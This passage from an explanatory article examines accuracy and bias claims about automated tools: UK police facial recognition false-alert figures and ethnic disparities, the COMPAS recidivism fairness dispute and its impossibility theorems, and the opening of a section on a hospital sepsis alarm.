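A page for teachers needs more, because a wrong flag can harm a student. Turnitin already publishes much of it, and it is right not to use overall accuracy, which it calls too easy to manipulate. It could add the PPV at a few base rates. With the white paper's figures, if 1% of all essays were AI-written, about 64 of every 100 flagged essays would be AI-written, and if 10% were, about 95 would be. The page should also explain that the percentage on a report is a share of the text, and give the minimum length, the error rates for non-native writers, the date of the test, and the sensitivity for each language model that students commonly use, including those the company has not tested. Turnitin could publish new figures in its release notes each time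 it updates the detector.

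## Facial recognition by UK police: false matches, denominators and ethnic differences

Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a set of numbers and scores how similar it is to other faces on file. British police use it mainly in two ways. With live facial recognition, cameras in a public place scan passers-by, and the software compares each face with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police are looking for. With retrospective facial recognition, an officer searches a database of custody photographs for a match to a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera. In both cases, the police can set the threshold, the minimum similarity score that counts as a possible match.

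A false match on the street can lead officers to stop a passer-by, while one in a database search can make a suspect of someone whose photograph the police already hold. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, and the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, have both published reassuring claims about how often false matches happen and whether they affect everyone equally.

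### One set of counts, several percentages

From September 2024 to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces and raised 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* gives a false alert rate of "just 0.0003%", which is the 10 false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. Dividing them by the number of alerts gives 0.48%, about 1,500 times as much. A 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, also gives the 0.0003% rate, along with the number of correct alerts, 2,067.

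| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a scanned face set off a false alert? | 10 / 3,147,436 | 0.0003%, or 1 in 315,000 |
| How often is an alert false? | 10 / 2,077 | 0.48%, or 1 in 208 |
| How many arrests were there per 100 alerts? | 962 / 2,077 | 46 |
| How often does the software miss someone on the watchlist? | Nobody has the counts | Unknown |

The first answer is the false positive rate, which helps a commuter decide whether to worry about the cameras. (Strictly, the denominator should leave out people on the watchlist, but they are too few to matter.) An officer who has just received an alert needs the second answer, which is one minus the PPV. Both answers are good news for the Met. But a reader would be wrong to think that only three alerts in a million are mistaken, because a PPV of 99.5% means that about one alert in 200 is.

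The unit in the first row is one face scan, so someone who walks past the cameras every morning is counted each time and runs a small risk of a false match each time.

A correct alert means that the person is on the watchlist, which includes people who must obey court conditions as well as people wanted for arrest. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, complained that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The arrest figures are consistent with both that complaint and a PPV of 99.5%.

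### The British Transport Police pilot

The British Transport Police tried live facial recognition cameras at some of London's busiest stations. According to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), which cites the newspaper Metro, the cameras scanned more than 330,000 faces and raised one alert, which was false.

This pilot produced one false alert in 330,000 faces (0.0003%), about the same as the 1.05 expected at the Met's rate per face. But that was its only alert, so 100% of its alerts were wrong. The two operations differed in the number of correct alerts, which depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past. The Met had one correct alert for every 1,523 faces, and at that rate the pilot would have produced about 217 correct alerts.

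The next table keeps the Met's false alert rate fixed and changes only the number of correct alerts.

| Correct alerts per million faces | False alerts per million faces | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 657 (the Met, 2024–25) | 3.2 | 99.5% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 24% |
| 0 (the station pilot) | 3.2 | 0% |

This is the base-rate effect from the mammography problem. The PPV of 99.5% depends on the Met's watchlists and van locations as well as its software, so buying the same software does not give another force the same PPV. The number of arrests per face scanned varies even within London. Police told a local newspaper that cameras in Westminster scanned more than a million faces during 2025 and led to 147 arrests, as reported in Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. That is at most one arrest per 6,800 faces,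 compared with one per 3,300 for the whole force in the year to September. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition in March 2026, and the Home Office plans to buy 40 more vans so that every force can use it, including in places where few wanted people pass.

The length of the watchlist also affects the false positive rate. The software compares each passer-by with every photograph on the list, so each extra photograph is another chance of a false match. If the list held 10,000 photographs, one false alert per 315,000 faces would mean about one per 3 billion comparisons. Doubling the list would roughly double the false alerts, though it might also produce more correct ones. A force can therefore get a very low false alert rate per face by using a short watchlist.

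### The dispute of 2019

People argued over the same two denominators when the Met first trialled live facial recognition. In 2019 Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex published a study of six of the trials. They could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct, and news reports said the system was wrong 81% of the time. The Met replied that its error rate was 1 in 1,000, because it divided the errors by all the faces scanned.

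Both sides calculated their figures correctly. The 81% is the share of matches that nobody confirmed as correct, including four matches to people whom officers lost in the crowd. Without those four, the figure would be 30 out of 38, or 79%. The 81% figure was more useful for judging how much an officer should trust an alert, and the Met's reply did not address it.

Both measures have improved since then. Deployment records cited by South East Londoner, a local news site, show that false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure may rest on very few cases, since seven false alerts out of eight would give exactly 87.5%. Even so, campaigners who still quote 81% as the error rate of today's cameras are wrong, as are officials who quote 0.0003% as the chance that an alert is mistaken.

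### The matches that nobody sees

The Met's figures don't include the system's sensitivity. To calculate it, the police would need to know how many people on the watchlist walked past the cameras, including those the software missed. The system deletes the biometric data of everyone who doesn't match, and there is no other record of who was there. The 2,067 correct alerts could account for nearly all of the listed people who passed the cameras or only half of them. The station pilot is hard to interpret for the same reason, because the cameras may have missed wanted people or there may have been none to find.

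The Met runs its cameras at a threshold of at least 0.6, typically 0.64. It could lower its published false alert rate by raising the threshold, but that rate would not include the extra missed matches.

A staged test can estimate sensitivity. Testers put volunteers' photographs on a watchlist, send the volunteers past the cameras a known number of times and count the alerts. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the Met and South Wales Police's system in an operational setting and published the results in its *Equitability study* (2023). Such a test is the best evidence available, but street conditions may be harder. POST lists crowds, poor images and partly hidden faces among the causes of error, and says the error rate can rise by "up to 9.3%" outside a testing environment. Without the starting rate and the kind of error, we can't tell what that increase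 means for passers-by.

### Eight of the ten false alerts

Eight of the ten people whom the Met's cameras wrongly flagged were Black. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the Met said the sample was very small and that any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant".

A result is statistically significant, by the usual convention, if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. To check the Met's statement, suppose that the software is equally likely to make a mistake about any face. Each false alert then falls on a Black person with probability p, the share of scanned faces that were Black. The chance that at least eight of ten do so is

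45 × p⁸ × (1 − p)² + 10 × p⁹ × (1 − p) + p¹⁰

The three terms are the chances that exactly eight, nine and ten of the ten alerts involve Black people. The 45 is the number of ways to choose eight alerts from ten.

| Share of scanned faces that were Black | Chance of eight or more out of ten | False alert rate for Black people, compared with everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 1 in 255 | 7.8 times |
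| 40% | 1 in 81 | 6 times |
| 50% | 1 in 18 | 4 times |
| 60% | 1 in 6 | 2.7 times |

The Met's statement is just about true at 50% and false at 40%. It becomes true at about 49%, or about 44% with a two-sided test, which also allows for an equally lopsided result in the other direction. So the claim depends on the ethnic mix of the people who walked past the cameras, which neither the Met's announcement nor the BBC's report of it gives.

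Research by Zoë Garbett, a member of the London Assembly, found that more than half of the deployments in 2024 were in areas with a higher than average Black population, including Thornton Heath (40%), Northumberland Park (36%) and Deptford High Street (34%). These percentages cover residents rather than passers-by, and most of the deployments in the Met's report came later. But if 40% is near the top of the range, and about a million faces a year come from the tourist streets of Westminster, it seems unlikely that close to half of all the faces scanned belonged to Black people. The Met could settle the question by having observers record the ethnicity of a sample of passers-by at each deployment and publishing the results with the alerts.

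Even if the Met is right, the lack of significance means little, because ten alerts are too few to reveal anything but a huge difference. Suppose that 40% of the faces were Black and that the software was twice as likely to flag a Black person wrongly. The difference would be significant only if eight or more of the ten alerts involved Black people, which would happen about one time in eight. The other seven times, the Met could truthfully report that the difference was not significant.

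Big Brother Watch's statement that 80% of the innocent people flagged were Black is also correct, but it doesn't measure risk. If 40% of the faces scanned were Black, the chance of a false alert on each pass was 1 in 157,000 for a Black person and 1 in 944,000 for anyone else. A fair statement would include both that the risk is small for both groups and that it is six times larger for Black people.

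Black people can be falsely matched more often even if the software is no worse at telling Black faces apart. If they make up a larger share of the watchlist than of the crowd, a Black passer-by is compared with more faces that resemble theirs. The cause could affect who has to fix the problem, but a passer-by who is wrongly matched has the same experience either way.

The Met also relies on the 2023 laboratory test. The police's own summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), says the live system has settings at which demographic differences are not statistically significant. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* says the system is "accurate and balanced with regard to ethnicity and gender" at the thresholds the force uses. POST says there was no difference in performance between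 population groups. Over these two restatements, a failure to detect a difference came to be reported as a finding that there was none.

### The High Court ruling and the case for the cameras

In February 2024, before the period covered by the ten alerts, cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. He says they held him for 30 minutes. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court over its policy on live facial recognition.

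Thompson and Carlo lost their High Court case in April 2026. According to the judges' summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), they argued only that the Met's September 2024 policy on live facial recognition left officers too much freedom to choose where to use it and whom to look for, in breach of the rights to privacy, expression and assembly. They did not argue that the technology is unlawful in principle. The court found that the policy's limits on locations, watchlists and authorisation were clear enough.

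The judges said that they were not concerned with the technology's merits as a policing tool. The claimants also did not bring a challenge under the public sector equality duty, which obliges public bodies to consider the effects of their policies on different groups. According to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*, the judgment describes the risk of racial discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted". So the ruling is not evidence about error rates for any group. Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, nonetheless took it to show that "fairness, accuracy and accountability were part of the design from the beginning". Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, on the day of the ruling, that the decision was set to be appealed.

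The police have a better argument in the cameras' results. The Met counts more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, about a quarter of them for violence against women and girls, and more than 1,400 people charged or cautioned. One man arrested at the Carnival had been wanted by the courts for nearly ten years. None of the ten false alerts led to an arrest. Officers did not stop four of the people wrongly flagged and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The Met says around 80% of Londoners support the cameras.

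Even if 962 arrests could reasonably justify ten brief mistakes, the arrest total doesn't show how many of those people officers would have found in other ways, or whether the mistakes followed an ethnic pattern. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, records that Essex Police paused its own live cameras after finding potential accuracy and bias risks.

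### Searching the Police National Database

Police forces across the UK search for unknown suspects in the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports about 25,000 searches a month. The Home Office has used Cognitec's software for these searches. In December 2025 it published the National Physical Laboratory's test of that software, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

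The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) to search about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. In 3,513 searches, the database also contained the volunteer's own photograph. The true positive identification rate, or sensitivity, is the share of these searches that found it. In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer was absent, so any match was false. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that returned at least one match above the threshold. Its denominator is searches for people who aren't in the database, so it isn't directly comparable with the Met's 0.0003% of faces.

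With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.9%. A provider could truthfully advertise that figure, but without a threshold the software returns a list of candidates even when the person is not in the database.

| Threshold | Right person found | False: all | False: white | False: Asian | False: Black | False: Black men | False: Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
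| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

(Thresholds for different software are not comparable, so 0.8 here is not necessarily stricter than the Met's 0.64.)

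At a threshold of 0.8, searches using photographs of people who were not in the database produced a false match 5.5% of the time for Black people and 0.04% of the time for white people. The overall rate of 2.7% averages over this difference, and the 5.5% averages over a further difference between Black men and Black women. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

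The ratio between groups is much less certain than the fact that they differ. Dividing 5.5% by 0.04% suggests that false matches were about 140 times as common for Black people as for white people. But the laboratory puts the standard error of the white rate at 0.04%, as large as the rate itself, as would happen if one white volunteer had caused all of that group's false matches. At a threshold of 0.7, with far more errors to count, the ratio is 4.4. The rate for Black women is based on 60 volunteers and has a 95% interval of about 5% to 15%.

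Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed all the false matches, but the software then found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones. Missing a suspect benefits the suspect, so this gap harms different people than a gap in false matches does. Equal treatment on one measure can occur alongside unequal treatment on another, and the COMPAS case is a starker example.

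### What a match is worth, and to whom it happens

The base rate is the share of searches that are for someone whose photograph is in the database. If the base rate were 10% and the police used a threshold of 0.8, about 99 of every 1,000 searches with photographs of Black women would find the right person, and about 89 would return only wrong people. About 53% of the searches that returned a match would therefore have found the right person. The same calculation for white people gives more than 99%. With a base rate of 50%, the figure for Black women would rise to 91%.

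These calculations probably make the software look more accurate than it is in real use. The volunteers' photographs were sharp and mostly well posed, while images in real searches can come from poor CCTV. The real database is also roughly a hundred times larger than the test one, which gives each search far more chances of a false match at the same threshold. However, an officer looks at the candidates before anyone acts on them, and the laboratory did not measure how many mistakes that check removes.

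A false match puts at risk someone in the database who looks like the person in the photograph and usually belongs to the same ethnic group. The laboratory estimated who would be wrongly returned if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. Black people would account for about 10% of the searches but, at a threshold of 0.7, 25% of the people wrongly returned as top candidates. White men would account for 69% of the searches and 29% of the wrong candidates. The laboratory also notes that the choice of photographs to search can matter more than bias in the software. If the police search for one group more often, members of that group will appear on more candidate lists even when the software's error rates are equal across groups.

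### How police chiefs raised the threshold and lowered it again

The Home Office described the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". Whether that description is fair depends on the threshold in daily use. The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council would not disclose it to Wilding and Boffey, the reporters who had obtained the council's documents (*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*).

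The documents show that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The council ordered a higher threshold, which made the differences between groups much smaller but cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the documents describe a "once effective tactic" that gave results of limited benefit. The council reversed the order the following month.

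The fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many useful leads were lost, because a potential match may be wrong. In the laboratory, moving from the loosest of the five thresholds to the strictest reduced sensitivity by only 8 percentage points. So either many of the lost matches were false, or the photographs that officers use are so much worse than the volunteers' that genuine matches also scored low. These explanations support opposite decisions about the threshold. Forces could distinguish between them by following up a sample of the lost matches, but nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone did so before the council lowered the threshold.

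The remaining safeguard is the officer who reviews the candidates. Police had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee the forces, called the absence of known harm "more by luck than design" (APCC, 2025). POST links the technology to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. In November 2026 the police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence to be followed up with further enquiries, not evidence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), summarising the Guardian's coverage, adds that officers relied too heavily on results in a small number of cases. All users of the database receive training, according to the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec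 FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* (2025), but the investigator who receives a match may not be the person who ran the search.

In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the regulator's deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the office about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Police chiefs had known for more than a year. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and had updated it several times since, so the results shouldn't be used to judge the company's current product.

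The searches do solve crimes. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* gives the example of a man who admitted burgling 79 properties after a search identified him. Such results are a reason to keep using the tool, but they don't justify withholding its error rates. In November 2026 the government announced in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* that it intends to pass a law on these technologies and set up an independent body to enforce standards.

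### "No statistically significant bias"

In response to the findings, the Home Office told reporters that it had bought a replacement algorithm, independently tested, "which has no statistically significant bias". Most people would take this to mean that the new software makes mistakes equally often for everyone.

"No statistically significant bias" means only that a test did not find a difference large enough to rule out chance. Whether a test can do that depends on its size as well as on the software, so a test of very few people can easily find no significant bias even when the software is biased. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the test of the new software, reported that at a threshold of 2010 (Idemia's scores run into the thousands), the false positive identification rate was 6.6% for Black people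 and 3.5% for white people. The p-value, the probability of differences at least this large between the ethnic groups if their true rates were the same, was 0.088. Because this is above 0.05, the laboratory did not count the difference as significant.

The rate for Black people was nearly double. The laboratory's standard errors give a 95% interval for the gap of about 0 to 6 percentage points, so the result is compatible with equal rates and also with a gap twice as large as the one observed. If the test had found the same two rates with four times as many people, the gap would have been highly significant. The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the variation between groups is not statistically significant, so a smaller test makes a system more likely to qualify.

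The evidence for Idemia's software is much stronger than this phrase conveys. At every threshold from 3052 to 3981, it made no errors for any group. It found the right person in all 3,513 searches where there was one to find, and returned nobody in the other 3,914. The Home Office could have published those counts instead.

A system that makes no errors in a test may still make some in use. By a standard rule of thumb, if something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n, which is 0.08% for 3,914 searches. But these searches are not independent, because the laboratory searched for the same people repeatedly and some faces are more easily confused than others. If we count people instead of searches, none of the 60 Black women produced a false match, so the true rate among such women could still be as high as about one in twenty. The good photographs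 and small database also limit what this result shows.

The conclusion also holds only for those thresholds. In a more careful sentence, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, the Home Office said the algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". After what happened in 2024, it matters whether the police will use those settings. A published statement should name the threshold and be revised if forces persuade the council to change it.

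Showing that groups have equal error rates takes a much larger test than merely failing to find a difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a false positive rate of 2% in one group against 1% in another, testers would need about 2,300 people in each group, if they searched for each person once. They should also say beforehand how big a gap they would regard as harmless, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit. If testing that many people isn't possible, the provider can publish each group's rate with its confidence interval and the number of people tested, and leave out the word "bias".

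### IntelliVision's claim of zero bias

IntelliVision, an American company that sells facial recognition software, went further than the Home Office and claimed that its product had zero gender or racial bias. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of having no evidence for this. The agency also disputed the company's claims that the software was among the most accurate on the market and had been trained on millions of faces. The training set contained images of about 100,000 people, and the company had used software to make variants of those images.

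No test could have supported the claim about bias, because small differences between groups could exist even with a flawless result for every group, like Idemia's. Under the settlement, which became final in January 2025, IntelliVision may not misrepresent how accurate its software is or how well it works for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. It must have competent and reliable testing to support any such claim.

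The Home Office is in a better position than IntelliVision was because it commissioned and published an outside test, so anyone can see how much the phrase leaves out. The Met has counts of false alerts by ethnicity but has not compared them with the ethnic mix of the crowd, so its statement that the imbalance is not significant can't be checked in the same way.

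## COMPAS: two correct claims about racial bias that conflict

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answer a questionnaire, and the software turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10. It labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county mainly uses the scores to decide whom to release before trial.

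In *Machine Bias*, an article for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) called COMPAS biased against Black people. Northpointe, the company that sold the software, published a critique rejecting the charge. Both sides' main figures were correct and can be calculated from the same counts. The British police could shrink the ethnic gaps in their false match rates by raising a threshold, but for COMPAS, closing one gap tends to open another.

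### The two sets of figures

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 to later criminal records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and a medium or high score as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
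| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 52% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among people with no new arrest, the software flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as white ones. Among people with a new arrest, it failed to flag 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white ones. Northpointe emphasised the PPV, which was about the same for both groups, so flagged Black and white defendants were roughly equally likely to be arrested again.

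Northpointe also objected to ProPublica counting medium scores as flags. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that, according to the company's own manual, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low scores. Counting only high scores lowered the false positive rates to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but raised the ratio between them from about two to about three.

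In another reply, ProPublica wrongly claimed that a flagged white defendant was more likely to reoffend than a flagged Black one. It based this on likelihood ratios, which divide sensitivity by the false positive rate and measure how much a flag raises the odds of a new arrest. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, so a flag raised the odds more for white defendants. But white defendants started from a lower base rate, and in ProPublica's own table, 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended, compared with 63% of flagged Black defendants.

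### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected. Let p be a group's base rate. True flags make up sensitivity × p of the whole group, and false flags make up false positive rate × (1 − p). The PPV fixes the ratio of false flags to true flags at (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

false positive rate × (1 − p) = sensitivity × p × (1 − PPV)/PPV

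Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives the identity:

false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × sensitivity

| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 0.448 |
| White defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 0.235 |

The identity only rearranges the four cells of the two-by-two table, so the figures would fit it exactly for any tool, but it helps to explain the gap. If PPV and sensitivity had been the same for both groups, the difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91, because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who had a new arrest.

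When base rates differ between groups, a tool with equal PPVs cannot also have equal sensitivities and equal false positive rates unless its flags are always right. Northpointe therefore could not have removed every gap by choosing a different threshold.

### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's result concerns tools that flag people or don't. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions:

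- The scores are calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of the people given a 30% risk reoffend, whichever group they belong to.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A tool can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let x be the average score of people who reoffend and y the average score of those who don't, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so p × x + (1 − p) × y = p. Rearranged, this is

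y = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − x)

If p differs between the groups, the same x and y can satisfy the equation for both only when x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. With equal base rates, a tool could meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, though such a tool would be useless. But equal base rates don't guarantee that a tool will meet the conditions.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem applies to any way of assigning probabilities, including a judge's own estimates, so abandoning the software would not avoid the problem.

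### What "equally accurate" leaves out

Northpointe could truthfully have called COMPAS equally accurate for Black and white defendants. ProPublica calculated concordance, a relative of the AUROC, and found 62.3% for Black defendants and 62.5% for white defendants. Overall accuracy was also similar, at 64% and 67%. Most readers would take "equally accurate" to mean that defendants who didn't reoffend were equally likely to be scored as high risk whatever their race, but the false positive rates differed by race.

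A bias statement therefore has to name its measure, and preferably give more than one. For COMPAS it could read:

> Among defendants we rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest within two years. Among defendants with no new arrest, we had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants medium or high risk. Among defendants with a new arrest, we had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk. These figures come from people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014.

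The date and place matter because a measure that is equal across groups can become unequal when one group's base rate changes. Suppose two groups each have a base rate of 40%, and in both a tool flags 70% of people who will have a new arrest and 30% of those who won't. Its PPV is 61% for both groups. If one group's base rate falls to 20% and the error rates stay the same, that group's PPV falls to 37%. A provider's promise that a flag meant the same for everyone would then be false, even though the error rates would still be equal.

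An error in ProPublica's data had a similar effect on the published figures. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the data set contained too many reoffenders, which raised the two-year base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, but it raised the PPV. At the corrected base rate, the same error rates give an overall PPV of about 52%, not 61%. The first two figures in the statement above are therefore probably too high.

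### Which errors matter, and to whom

Impossibility results don't make every measure equally important. A judge looking at a score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, so the judge has reason to care about PPV and calibration. In its first answer to Northpointe, ProPublica pointed out that things look very different to defendants whom the software wrongly classifies as future criminals. Those defendants have reason to care about the false positive rate.

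The effect of these errors also depends on how the score is used. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which a flagged defendant gets the longest allowed sentence and anyone else gets the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average sentences would then differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the two sentences. If the sentences were 12 months apart, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white ones. If a flag led to a place on a support programme instead, the sensitivity gap would matter more, because the software would overlook a larger share of the white defendants who needed help.

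Black defendants score higher partly because they have more prior arrests, as Northpointe's defenders say, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. Chouldechova found that among defendants who were not arrested again, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

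### Narrowing the gaps

A provider can't close every gap, but it can choose which ones to narrow. One option is to keep the PPVs equal and lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants. Chouldechova calculates that the software would then have to miss around 70% of the Black defendants who are later rearrested, compared with 28% in the Broward data.

The provider could instead give both groups the white defendants' error rates. By the identity, the PPV would then be 70% for Black defendants and 59% for white ones. Chouldechova thinks that accepting unequal PPVs may be the best approach in some cases, and suggests separate thresholds for the two groups as one way to do it. But separate thresholds could give two people with the same score different labels because of their race. Real scores may also be unable to achieve these rates, because the identity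 shows only which combinations are arithmetically possible.

Better prediction would narrow the gaps without this trade-off. If PPV were 90% and sensitivity 70% for both groups, the Broward base rates would produce false positive rates of 8% and 5%, a gap of 3 percentage points instead of 21. But COMPAS seems to have reached a ceiling of around 65% overall accuracy, about the same as people with no expertise in criminal justice (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*).

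### Rearrest is not reoffending

All these figures count a new arrest as a new crime. But police arrest some innocent people, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch reoffenders from one group, the difference in base rates is partly due to policing.

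Differences in how often police catch reoffenders could have a large effect. Suppose that 60% of each group reoffended, and that the police caught 86% of the Black reoffenders and 66% of the white ones, regardless of their scores. This would produce the base rates in ProPublica's data. But the share of flagged people who reoffended would be 73% for Black defendants and 90% for white ones, so Northpointe's claim would no longer hold. The false positive rates would be 39% and 9%, a wider gap than the one ProPublica reported. Nobody knows the true rates, so this calculation shows only how much the results depend on them.

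Cofone and Khern-am-nuai use this objection to challenge the common view that making a risk score fairer reduces public safety. If arrest records exaggerate the risk from Black defendants, a constraint that lowers their scores might make the scores worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crimes. The argument is plausible, but no one can test it directly without data on who actually reoffends.

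They also used three statistical methods to compare Black defendants with other defendants who had similar recorded characteristics. They found that Black defendants' scores were 12% to 19% higher. They regard this as evidence that race causes higher scores, which simply comparing error rates can't show. However, ProPublica's data don't include the questionnaire answers behind the scores, so differences in those answers could explain part of the gap.

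Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, tested whether COMPAS scores predict a new arrest better than they predict things they are not supposed to measure. The AUROC was 0.70 for a new arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. After adjusting for the different base rates of these outcomes, a formal test did not establish that the scores predicted arrest better than youth or race. The result for race narrowly missed the required level (p = 0.0255 against a limit of 0.025), and failing the test is inconclusive. Coston adds that the data leave out defendants who stayed in jail and had no chance to reoffend, although courts use the scores to judge them too.

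### Risk scores still in use

Ten years after the dispute, COMPAS remains in wide use. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections uses it from intake onwards to assess the risk of reoffending and decide which programmes people need. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a study of a New Mexico jail, reports that hundreds of American jurisdictions use the tool. The study calls for continuous monitoring because a tool's performance can get worse over time or differ between populations. It compares scores with misconduct in custody, so its results would not show how well COMPAS predicts new arrests.

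Michigan's accuracy claim for a newer tool is also incomplete. The state planned to start testing the tool on 1 December 2026 and will use it to help decide how much freedom prisoners have inside prison. Officials expect its predictions of future violence to be about 30% more accurate, but Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, reports that the announcement doesn't explain how the state calculated the figure. If the existing method were right 65% of the time, "30% more accurate" could mean 95% (30 percentage points more), 84.5% (30% more correct predictions) or 75.5% (30% fewer errors).

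## The Epic Sepsis Model: one product, many accuracy figures

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute calculated their percentages from the same counts, but researchers who test hospital sepsis alarms often start from different counts, because they disagree about who had sepsis, when it began, and whether to count patients or alerts. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors often miss them.

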